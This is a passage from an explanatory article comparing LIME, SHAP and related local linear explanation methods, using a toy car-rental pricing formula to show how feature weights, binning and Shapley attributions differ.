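# Local linear explanations: feature importance, additive attribution and linear proxy models compared

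## What a local linear explanation is

A local linear explanation is a short formula that accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model. It multiplies each input feature by a single number, its weight, and adds up the results. Researchers and engineers use such formulas to find out why a model too complicated to read gave a particular loan application a low score or a particular photograph the wrong label. The two best-known methods are LIME (2016), which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of one input, and SHAP (2017), which divides one output among the features by a rule from game theory. Both commonly present their results as a bar chart with one bar per feature, but a long bar can mean different things in the two charts, which causes much of the difficulty with these methods.

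### Querying a black box

A trained model is a function that maps features to a prediction. The features are the recorded properties of one case, such as a patient's symptoms or the words of an e-mail. The prediction is a label or the probability of a label in classification, and a number such as a price in regression. If f is the model and x is one input, the prediction is f(x).

Unlike some simpler models, a black-box model is too complex to read. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses the term when people cannot understand the reasoning behind the function and the output gives no clue to it. The cause is often size. For example, *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that needs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify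 a single picture.

A much smaller case is easier to work with. Suppose a car-rental firm sets its prices with a program that takes two features, the number of days and the number of extras (a child seat, say, or a second driver). The program computes

price = days × (extras + 1)

so a rental of 4 days with 1 extra costs 4 × 2 = 8. The customer never sees this formula. She can only type in a pair of numbers and read off the price, and a method that explains the price has no more access than she does. The program is the black-box model f, the booking of 4 days and 1 extra is the explained input x, and f(x) is 8. No one would need an explanation method for a one-line formula, of course, but with a one-line formula anyone can check the explanation against the truth.

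A model-agnostic method only feeds inputs to a model and reads its outputs, so it can explain a neural network, a large collection of decision trees or the rental program in the same way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, gave several practical reasons for using such methods. Developers can replace the model and keep the form of explanation their users know. They can also compare two models using the same kind of explanation. The explanation can use different features from the model. For example, many text classifiers work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, but the explanation can refer to the words themselves.

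The same authors conceded some drawbacks. Where the law requires an exact account of a decision, a black box may be unacceptable whatever explanation comes with it. Explanations of different predictions may also disagree, because a flexible model can use one feature differently depending on the rest. In the rental program, for example, one more extra adds 4 to the price of a four-day rental but only 1 to the price of a one-day rental, so no single figure for "the effect of an extra" is right for every customer.

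A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, while a local one covers a single prediction. Explanations are made local mainly because a model may behave more simply near one input than it does overall. Christoph Molnar gives the example of apartment prices in *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of his online book on interpretable machine learning. Apartment prices may not rise linearly with size, but the price of one particular 100-square-metre apartment may still change linearly when its size goes up or down by 10 square metres. A simple local explanation may not describe the model as a whole. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn that features that matter globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa.

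### The linear formula, term by term

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. It starts from the idea that a simple model is its own best explanation. A complex model needs a separate explanation model, which the paper defines as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". The explanation is therefore a function, usually written g, whose outputs we can compare with those of the original model, f.

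In a local linear explanation, g has the form

g(z) = w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + wF·zF

The input z is either x, the input being explained, or an altered version of it. F is the number of features, and z1 to zF are their values in z. The weights are w1 to wF, one per feature, and the constant w0 is the value of g when z1 to zF are all zero. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to define the whole class, with the condition that g should approximate f in the neighbourhood of x.

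For the rental, one such formula is

g = −4 + 2·days + 4·extras

The weights come from the gradient, the list of a function's slopes at one point. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. At 4 days and 1 extra, the price rises by 2 per day and by 4 per extra. The constant is −4 because the formula must give the right price for the actual booking, and −4 + 8 + 4 = 8. It isn't a real price, since the program charges 0 for zero days and no extras. The formula is accurate near the booking. For 5 days and 2 extras it gives 14, and the program charges 15. For the more distant case of 10 days and 5 extras, it gives 36, and the program charges 60.

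The slopes of most black boxes are not directly available. A method can instead query f at a number of inputs and find the weights of g by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between g and f. This is the standard way to fit a linear model to data, and *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) lists the squared difference as a common measure of error in regression. In an explanation, g is compared with the outputs of f rather than with observed outcomes.

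Local linear explanations use a simple form partly because of who has to read them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that specialists may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while lay readers may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. They also point out that a linear formula is not always readable, since nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of weights at once.

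Each term in g contains one feature, so g cannot represent the multiplication in the rental program, or any other case in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The combined effect ends up in the weights of the separate features instead. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues explained how a neural network judged the sentence "This is not bad." to be positive, and both "not" and "bad" received positive weights. Neither word is positive on its own, but a linear formula could represent their combined effect only by giving each a positive weight.

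### Three names for one class

Local linear explanations have three common names in the literature, which Amparore and colleagues treat as synonyms: "feature importance models", which they trace to Guidotti and colleagues; "additive feature attribution methods", from Lundberg and Lee; and "linear proxy models", from Gilpin and colleagues. Each name refers to a different aspect of the formula, and the original authors used them for different sets of methods.

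"Feature importance" is the loosest of the three terms. Guidotti and colleagues define it as returning the features that the black box uses together with their weights, and they allow this as a global or a local explanation. Of the methods they list under this heading, only LIME explains single predictions, while the others describe a model as a whole. They emphasize how to read the weights. For linear models, the sign of a feature's contribution shows whether it raises or lowers the output, and the size shows how much it influences the prediction. Their definition doesn't require the weights to add up to anything or to form a formula that one could run.

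Lundberg and Lee's definition of "additive feature attribution" requires g to be a linear function of binary variables, so every z is 1 or 0. A 1 means that the feature keeps its value in x, and a 0 means that it counts as absent. In practice, "absent" usually means that another value replaces it, such as a grey patch in an image or a typical value in a table. The sum of the constant and all the weights approximates the prediction f(x). In the rental example, the days variable is now 1 for "4 days, as booked", and its weight is the part of the price credited to those four days together, rather than the price of one more day.

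Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, fit their definition. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, work backwards through a neural network from the output to the inputs. The remaining three, like SHAP, are based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

The term "linear proxy model" emphasizes approximation. Gilpin and colleagues use "proxy model" for a simpler model that behaves like the original, and LIME is their only example of a linear one. They value proxies because a proxy "can be run and evaluated according to its faithfulness to the original system". One can also measure a linear proxy's complexity by counting its non-zero weights, and so compare how faithful different methods are with the same number of non-zero weights. Gilpin and colleagues place DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation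 instead among salience maps, which highlight the parts of the input or computation that matter most.

The three names describe the same form of formula but cover different sets of methods. Two of the six methods that Lundberg and Lee unified are not proxies in Gilpin and colleagues' scheme, and Guidotti and colleagues' heading includes global methods that neither of the other names covers. LIME is the only method that all three groups include, which may be why the names came to seem interchangeable.

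The word "proxy" has since acquired another sense. Gilpin and colleagues use it for the linear formula, but in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) the proxy is a second language model that stands in for the black box, and LIME explanations made from it are used to explain the original model. On high-school computer-science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, explanations made from Qwen 72B predicted the behaviour of Qwen 32B with 83% accuracy, compared with 89% for Qwen 32B's own explanations and 61% for those from the much smaller Qwen 0.5B.

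### Neighbouring kinds of explanation

Readers can take "feature importance" to mean permutation importance, which is a global measure. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call their version model reliance. The analyst takes a set of cases with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among them, and divides the model's average error after the shuffling by its average error before. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, so the model relies heavily on the feature, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance.

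Permutation importance describes a model's accuracy over a population, and it can differ sharply from a local weight. If every past customer of the rental firm took exactly one extra, scrambling the extras would leave the error unchanged. Yet for the customer with 4 days and 1 extra, a second extra still adds 4 to the prediction.

A linear model trained directly on data has the same formula as a local linear explanation, but it makes the predictions itself, and its weights can be inspected from the start. *Methods Overview*, another part of Molnar's book, calls this interpretability by design and contrasts it with post-hoc interpretability, which starts from an existing model. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish accuracy, how well a model matches the true outcomes, from fidelity, how well an explanation matches the black box. The trained model is meant to have accuracy and the explanation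 fidelity, so if the black box misprices cars, a good explanation reproduces the mispricing.

Other explanations of single predictions do not use weights. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) covers several of them alongside feature importance. A rule states conditions that suffice for an outcome. For the rental, one true rule is "if the days are at least 4 and the extras at least 1, the price is at least 8". A small decision tree arranges such conditions as a series of tests, and the path an input takes through them is the explanation. The general framework in *Why Should I Trust You?* allows trees and rule lists as well as linear formulas. LIME is grouped with local linear explanations because the paper's experiments used linear formulas and most users have done the same.

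A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that gets a different prediction. Bodria and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels the review "The movie is not that bad" positive and "The movie is that bad" negative. The rental customer might learn that she would have paid 4 without the extra. This gives her a concrete alternative, but it does not divide the 8 between the days and the extra.

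### The puzzle in the rental price

The price of 8 for a booking of 4 days and 1 extra is awkward to divide between the days and the extra. A fifth day would raise the price by 2, to 10, while a second extra would raise it by 4, to 12. An explanation built from slopes therefore gives the extras twice the weight of the days.

We can now remove one feature at a time. With 4 days and no extra, the price is 4, half the original. With no days and 1 extra, it is 0. Nobody rents a car for zero days, but the program still returns a number, and explanation methods often query inputs that no customer would enter. On this test, most of the price seems due to the days.

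The readings are all correct, but they rank the two features in opposite orders. Removing the days lowers the price by 8 and removing the extra lowers it by 4. These reductions add up to 12, more than the whole price of 8, because each includes the part of the price that comes from multiplying the two features. A customer deciding whether to add a child seat needs the first pair of numbers, while one asking what she has paid for needs something closer to the second, with a fair way to split the part that the days and the extra share.

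## Linear proxy models: fitting a line near one input

A customer deciding whether to add a child seat needs to know the slopes of the pricing program. She can estimate them by changing her booking several times, noting the price each time, and fitting a linear formula to the results. This formula is a linear proxy model, and LIME is a general procedure for producing one. The formula's weights are slopes only for some ways of altering the input, and LIME's default settings for tabular data are not among them.

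### Recovering the slopes of the rental price

Starting from 4 days and 1 extra, the customer can move each feature up or down by one:

| Altered booking | Price |
|---|---|
| 5 days, 2 extras | 15 |
| 5 days, no extras | 5 |
| 3 days, 2 extras | 9 |
| 3 days, no extras | 3 |

The two five-day bookings cost 10 on average and the two three-day bookings cost 6. Two more days therefore add 4, or 2 per day. The bookings with 2 extras cost 12 on average and those with none cost 4, which gives a slope of 4 per extra. The average of all four prices is 8, so the least-squares formula is

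g = −4 + 2·days + 4·extras

This is the formula the gradient gave earlier, but the customer has found it using only queries. It is wrong by 1 on each of the four altered bookings and exactly right on her own.

Random changes lead to the same place. Let the altered bookings have 4 + u days and 1 + v extras, where u and v are independent draws from the same normal (Gaussian) distribution, centred on zero. The program accepts fractions, and the price is

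(4 + u) × (2 + v) = 8 + 2u + 4v + uv

The first three terms are already linear. The last term, uv, averages zero and is uncorrelated with u and v, so least squares leaves it in the error. With enough samples the fit is 8 + 2u + 4v, which is g written in terms of the changes.

A least-squares fit makes the average error small over the neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs, but it need not be exact at the explained input. In this example g equals f at x only because of how the program happens to calculate the price. If the price were the square of the number of days, the altered bookings would cost more on average than the real one, and the fitted line would pass above the true price at 4 days.

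### How LIME builds its formula

Adding a little noise works for days and extras, but nobody can add a little noise to a word. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) with text and images in mind, so it switches parts of the input on and off instead. For one explanation, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Write the explained input x as a simplified input x′, a list of ones. Each 1 stands for a part that a person can recognize, such as a word in a text or a "super-pixel" (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image.
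2. Make N altered copies of x′ by changing some of the ones to zeros. LIME picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
3. Turn each altered copy z′ back into a real input z, by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches, and query f for its output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight in the fit according to how close it is to x.
5. Choose at most K parts and fit a linear formula g to the outputs, using only those parts.

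For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one particular class, so each class gets its own explanation.

The kernel in step 4 is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. For text, the paper suggests cosine distance, which depends on the share of words that two texts have in common. Consider the four-word sentence "This is not bad." and a width of 0.25. A copy that keeps three of the words is at a distance of about 0.13 and counts 0.75 in the fit. A copy that keeps only one word is at a distance of 0.5 and counts 0.02. The fit therefore depends mostly on sentences that are nearly complete.

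LIME then looks for the formula g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum is the squared loss over all the altered copies, weighted so that an error on a close copy counts more than the same error on a distant one. The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. For a decision tree, it could be the tree's depth. For linear formulas, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise, so g can use at most K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME uses an approximate procedure called K-LASSO, which selects K features with Lasso regression and then finds their weights by least squares.

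Because f has to process every altered copy, the time an explanation takes depends mainly on the speed of f. In 2016, with 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees (a model that averages many decision trees) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes.

They also described two ways the method can fail. First, the simplified input may be unable to express what the model has learned. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, no set of patches can explain this, since the tone is everywhere in the image. Second, if f is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no linear formula that fits well. LIME can at least detect the second problem by measuring how well g fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

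### Two early experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. No one can check this on a black box, so they trained logistic regressions and decision trees, which people can read, and limited them to ten words per review. The models classified reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each category. LIME could also name up to ten words per review, and on average it recovered more than 90% of the words that the model used, for both kinds of model and both review categories. A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word from a tree's input often has no effect.

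This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right words when a model uses few of them. The test didn't measure whether the weights were the right size, and people usually want explanations of far more complicated models.

The paper's other well-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell wolves from huskies on just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

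| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of it. The fault was also easy to recognize once LIME had highlighted the snow. We can learn little from the experiment about faults that don't correspond to a visible patch.

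### What the software does with tables

The LIME software package also explains models that take tables of numbers. Unlike a word, which can be missing from a sentence, a numerical column such as days has no obvious "absent" state, so the package gets its zeros and ones by cutting each column into bins. By default the bins are quartiles, each holding about a quarter of the training data.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the rest of the default procedure. To make an altered input, the package picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and spread, cut off at the bin's edges. The black box f receives these values, while the linear formula g receives only a 1 for each feature that is in the same bin as x and a 0 for every other feature.

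The package makes 5,000 altered inputs by default and fits g by ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights and so pulls the weights towards zero (scikit-learn documentation for *Ridge*). The penalty has little effect with 5,000 samples and the usual settings; Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish the results from those of ordinary least squares.

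The kernel also uses only the zeros and ones, so an altered input's weight depends on how many features have left x's bins, not on how far they have moved. A value just outside x's bin counts the same as one at the far end of the data. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With this width, the kernel formula in the package's source code, *lime tabular*, gives an altered input that has left all of x's bins 41% of the weight of one that has left none, whatever the number of features. The default neighbourhood therefore covers most of the range of the training data.

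Garreau and von Luxburg derived formulas for the weights that this version of LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. If every sample counts equally, a feature's weight is the average output when the feature is in x's bin, minus the average output when it is in any other bin.

The rental program shows how far this can be from a slope. Suppose the firm's past rentals give the following bins, with the customer's booking in the second bin for both features:

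| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average days | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Average extras | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Across all bins, the samples average 7 days and 1.75 extras. Samples in the customer's bin for days have an average price of 4 × 2.75 = 11, while those in the other three bins average 8 × 2.75 = 22. The weight on days is therefore −11. For extras, the average prices are 7 × 2 = 14 in her bin and 7 × 3 = 21 in the others, so the weight is −7.

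Both weights are negative, although another day or another extra would raise her price. They are correct as comparisons, because her rental is shorter and has fewer extras than most, and both facts make it cheaper than a typical one. But a customer who took −11 as the effect of one more day would get even the direction wrong. These weights were calculated with all samples counting equally. With the default kernel they are about −10.6 and −6.6, so the problem remains.

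The formula also gives the wrong price for the customer's own booking. Its constant is 23.75, so it gives 23.75 − 11 − 7 = 5.75, while the program charges 8. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because the altered inputs depend only on which bins x falls into. If 3 days and 4 days are in the same bin, a customer who pays 6 and a customer who pays 8 get the same formula, apart from sampling noise, so it can't match both prices exactly.

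### Fitting without bins

Users can turn the bins off in the LIME package, which then fits g to the feature values themselves. According to the source code, it first divides each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Each weight is then a slope per standard deviation rather than per day or per extra. Some other implementations, such as the *iml* package, never use bins.

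To obtain the slopes at x, the customer must turn off the bins and also switch on the option "sample_around_instance", which centres the samples on her own booking, as in the calculation with u and v. By default, the package draws its samples around the average of the training data, which for the rental program is 7 days and 1.75 extras. If all samples counted equally, the fit would give 2.75 per day and 7 per extra, after conversion back to the original units. These are the slopes for an average booking. The default kernel gives more weight to samples near x, which lowers the slopes to about 2.4 and 5.6, but the slopes at her booking are 2 and 4.

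More generally, according to Garreau and von Luxburg, Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that LIME without bins produces explanations close to those of gradient-based methods. Bins therefore change what the weights measure, and two charts labelled "LIME" may not be comparable unless both used the same setting. The case for bins is that people may find a range easier to understand than a rate. "Between 3 and 5 days" describes the customer's own booking, while "2 per day" describes the effect of changes she may have no interest in making.

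### What is proved for simple models

If a model is simple enough, we know what a good explanation should look like and can check whether LIME provides it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, first did this for a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME. They proved that when f is linear, each feature's weight is, on average, proportional to the slope of f for that feature. They also proved that a poor choice of settings, such as the kernel width, can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

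Their second analysis, in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers the default kernel and any choice of bins. For a linear f, the weight on a feature is

(coefficient of the feature in f) × (average value in x's bin − average value in the other bins)

So each weight is proportional to the model's own coefficient, but the multiplier differs from feature to feature. Two features with the same coefficient can receive very different weights if x has an extreme value for one and a middling value for the other. The multiplier is negative when x's bin lies below the average of the others, which is what happened to the rental customer. (The rental program isn't linear, but the same comparison of averages appears in its weights.)

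The multiplier can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, each with training values spread evenly from −10 to 10, and an input near the centre. With four bins per feature, LIME gave clearly non-zero weights. With five bins and the same model and input, all ten weights dropped to nearly zero, because the input fell into the middle bin of every feature, where the average value is the same as the average across the other bins. This seems to me the most worrying of their results for everyday use, because a linear model is the easiest case for a linear explanation.

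Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for any f with bounded outputs, a feature that f does not use gets a weight of zero apart from sampling noise. They confirmed this on a model of wine quality that ignored six of its features, all of which received weights close to zero. But a weight near zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature, as the five-bin case shows.

Tree-like models are harder for LIME to explain. A decision tree divides the inputs into rectangular regions and gives the same output everywhere within a region. Suppose a rival firm charges 20 for rentals that are in the top quarter by number of days and in the same bin as our customer's by number of extras, and 8 for all other rentals. For a booking of 4 days and 1 extra, the price is constant nearby, so a local explanation should give both features a weight of about zero.

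If all samples count equally, LIME gives the extras a weight of 3. Samples in the customer's bin for extras cost 11 on average, because a quarter of them fall in the expensive region, while samples in the other bins average 8. The weight on days is −1 for a similar reason. The expensive region is far from the customer's booking but shares a bin with it on one feature, and the kernel's distance depends only on how many features fall in a different bin.

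Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact in an experiment. They trained a regression tree on a function of two features that was flat apart from a single bump, and used LIME to explain its predictions for three inputs. The weights were high for the input near the bump, as they should be. The other two inputs were far from the bump but in line with it on the first feature, and the weight on that feature was still high for both. The result extends to random forests, because LIME's weights for a sum of models equal the sum of its weights for each model. Such alignments are less common when there are many features, so the artefacts should be less visible there. A kernel that uses actual distances, rather than only the zeros and ones, might also reduce them.

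### Which step each variant changes

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues nearly fifty modifications of LIME and sorts them by which of its four steps they change: creating the features, generating the samples, fitting the formula or presenting the result. The table shows some of the main variants.

| Variant | Steps changed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| audioLIME | features, presentation | Splits music into sources such as vocals and drums, and lets users listen to the explanation |
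| GLIME | samples | Draws samples from a distribution centred more closely on x |
| ALIME | samples, fit | Uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs, to help generate samples and to measure their closeness |
| DLIME | features, samples, fit | Groups the training data into clusters and uses real neighbours of x in place of random samples |
| BayLIME | fit | Uses Bayesian regression, which can include prior knowledge about the weights |
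| OptiLIME | fit | Chooses the kernel width automatically |
| QLIME | fit | Fits a quadratic formula |
| LIMEtree | fit | Fits a regression tree |
| Anchors | all four | Produces if-then rules |

Many LIME variants change the samples. Standard tabular LIME draws each feature independently, so it can combine values that never occur together in real data, such as a very long rental with an extra that the firm offers only for weekends. The black box still returns an output for such an input, and that output affects the weights. DLIME avoids the problem by using real cases, and other variants sample from a model of the data. Changes to the fit often have a different purpose. BayLIME and OptiLIME, for example, are partly meant to make explanations vary less from one run to the next.

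QLIME, LIMEtree and Anchors do not use a linear formula. A quadratic formula could represent the rental price exactly, since it can include a term for days multiplied by extras. But the customer would then have to interpret that term as well, and she would no longer have one number per feature.

It is hard to tell which LIME variant works best. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the methods they covered had no public code, and that many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. An improvement over the original is weak evidence that a variant is better than the others.

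## Additive attribution: dividing a prediction among its features

A customer who asks what she has paid for wants the price of 8 divided between the days and the extra. An additive attribution does this by giving each feature a contribution, so that the contributions and a constant add up to the prediction. SHAP and several earlier methods calculate the contributions with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in 1953. Lundberg and Lee argue that the Shapley value is the only rule with certain desirable properties. To apply it to a model, someone must first decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and this decision can change the contributions completely.

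### Adding features in every order

Suppose that an absent feature has the value zero. The program can then receive four bookings:

| Features present | Booking | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days, 0 extras | 0 |
| Extras only | 0 days, 1 extra | 0 |
| Days only | 4 days, 0 extras | 4 |
| Both | 4 days, 1 extra | 8 |

We can build up the customer's booking one feature at a time. If we add the days first, they raise the price from 0 to 4, and the extra then raises it to 8, so each adds 4. If we add the extra first, it adds nothing, and the days then add 8. On average over the two orders, the days add 6 and the extra adds 2. These averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to the price of 8.

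For any number of features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The usual symbol for a contribution is φ (phi), with φ0 for the constant of the additive formula. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (F − |S| − 1)! / F! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the output when the features in S are already there. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, for example, there are six orders. Feature i comes first in two of them and last in two, and it comes second, after one particular feature, in one order for each of the other two features. The four sets therefore count 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

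We can also get the 6 and the 2 by splitting the price into 4 that the days produce alone and 4 that appears only when the days and the extra are both present. The Shapley value gives the first 4 to the days and splits the second equally between the days and the extra. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that any v can be split this way, into amounts that each appear only when a whole group of features is present. The Shapley value divides each amount equally among the members of its group.

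### Shapley values before SHAP

Several researchers used Shapley values to explain models before 2017. In 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin used them to divide R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains, among its predictors. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, credit Kruskal with a similar proposal in 1987. In this approach, the analyst makes a feature absent by leaving it out of the regression, so every subset of predictors needs a new fit. Dividing R² describes the whole regression, but Lundberg and Lee include the method among additive attributions because one can also compare the refitted models' predictions for a single input.

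Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions of black-box classifiers. According to Sarpong and Commey, their feature contributions already added up to the difference between the prediction and an expected output, as SHAP's do. They also proposed sampling instead of calculating over all subsets. Their 2014 method, Shapley sampling values, replaces absent features with values from the training data, so the model doesn't need refitting. Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in 2016, uses a nearly identical sampling method.

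Lundberg and Lee added the common definition that also covers LIME, argued that the Shapley value is the only acceptable choice within that definition, and introduced a new way to calculate Shapley values by regression.

### The argument for uniqueness

The argument has four premises:

1. Additive form: g is a constant plus one contribution for each feature that is present.
2. Local accuracy: g equals f exactly at the explained input, so the constant and the contributions add up to f(x).
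3. Missingness: a feature that is already missing from x gets a contribution of zero.
4. Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its contribution must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee conclude from these premises that the contributions must be Shapley values. They rely on a theorem about games that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. Any additive attribution with different weights, including LIME's, would then violate local accuracy or consistency.

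The attribution is additive by definition. Like any linear formula, it gives one number per feature and does not show interactions separately, in this case the 4 that the days and the extra produce together. Some later methods, including the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, also report amounts for groups of features.

Local accuracy requires the two attributions to sum to 8, which rules out the two simplest answers. Removing the days lowers the price by 8 and removing the extra lowers it by 4, for a total of 12. Adding only the days to an empty booking raises the price by 4 and adding only the extra raises it by 0, for a total of 4. But any pair of numbers that sums to 8 satisfies local accuracy, including 8 for the days and 0 for the extra. A linear proxy model can do without local accuracy.

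Missingness has almost no effect in ordinary use, because every feature of x usually counts as present. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows that dropping the missing features never changes the Shapley values of the others. Missingness is easy to confuse with a stronger requirement, usually called "dummy", that a feature the model never uses should get a contribution of zero.

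Consistency implies that a feature's contribution can depend only on what that feature adds to each set of other features. Suppose the firm introduces a surcharge of 2 per day. The customer's price rises from 8 to 16, but her extra still adds 0 to an empty booking and 4 to a booking of four days. Its contribution must therefore stay the same, and the Shapley value keeps it at 2. Dividing the price equally between the features would violate consistency, because the surcharge would raise the extra's share from 4 to 8.

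These premises still allow more than one answer. Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which means that two features must get the same contribution if they always add the same amount. Lundberg and Lee state that symmetry follows from consistency, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample, which adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over orders. In the rental example, if the days always come first, the days and the extra each get 4. If the extra always comes first, the days get 8 and the extra gets 0. Both rules satisfy all four premises for every model, but they violate symmetry. If the output is 1 with either of two features alone and 3 with both, a fixed order gives the first feature 1 and the second 2.

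The counterexample comes from a bachelor's thesis, but readers can check it by hand. Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in the theorem is wrong. It combines the weights for sets that leave out feature i with a sum over sets that contain it, and in one of his examples the contributions add up to 1 instead of 2. He proves a corrected theorem in which local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency together imply the Shapley value, as long as the last two properties refer only to features present in x. The original version with three properties still circulates, and Sarpong and Commey repeat it.

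Most people would accept symmetry, so the gap only slightly weakens the case for SHAP, though there are reasons to reject symmetry. In 2019 Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders that put causes before their effects. If the customer has to choose her days before the website offers her any extras, one could argue that only the order with the days first makes sense, which gives contributions of 4 and 4. Kumar and colleagues object that the contributions then depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causes.

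Shapley's own proof assumed additivity, meaning that the contributions for the sum of two games are the sums of the contributions for each. Kumar and colleagues question this premise because adding two games together has little meaning in itself, and they cite a textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. Young's theorem derives the Shapley value without assuming additivity. The Shapley value is still additive, though, so anyone who finds additivity unacceptable must also reject one of Young's premises.

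Kumar and colleagues illustrate their concern with a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each averages zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For inputs of 100 and 0.01, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This is defensible as a way to share out the output, because the product is zero when either feature is at its average, so neither contributes anything without the other. But someone who wants to change the output needs the slopes, which are 0.01 for the first feature and 100 for the second.

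### What replaces an absent feature

The theorem applies to a given v, and v depends on what replaces the absent features. The calculation above used zeros. Suppose instead that the customer compares her booking with a typical rental of 2 days and 1 extra, which costs 4. Both rentals include one extra, so in either order the extra adds nothing and her two additional days add 4. The contributions are 4 for the days and 0 for the extra, and the constant is 4.

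Both results are correct Shapley values for the same model and the same input. The first explains why she pays 8 rather than 0, and the second why she pays 8 rather than 4. A single reference input like this is called a fixed baseline. With a fixed baseline, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their values from x and all others have their baseline values.

The second approach averages over many background inputs. For each past rental, the method keeps the customer's values for the features in S, takes the rest from the past rental, and queries f. Then v(S) is the average output, called the marginal average. It ignores any dependence between the features in S and the others.

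The third approach, the conditional average, accounts for that connection by averaging f only over inputs that match x on the features in S. If S contains only the number of days, for example, v(S) is the average price of past four-day rentals.

To see how these approaches differ, suppose a small branch has made four rentals: two of 2 days without extras, one of 4 days without extras, and one of 4 days with 1 extra. Their average price is 4, so both averages give v = 4 for the empty set.

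- Under the marginal average, 4 days combined with the extras from each past rental cost 5 on average, and 1 extra combined with the days from each costs 6.
- Under the conditional average, the two four-day rentals cost 6 on average, and the only rental with an extra costs 8.

The Shapley formula then gives the last two rows of this table:

| Meaning of "absent" | Constant | Days | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|
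| Baseline of 0 days, 0 extras | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Baseline of 2 days, 1 extra | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal average over four rentals | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional average over four rentals | 4 | 1 | 3 |

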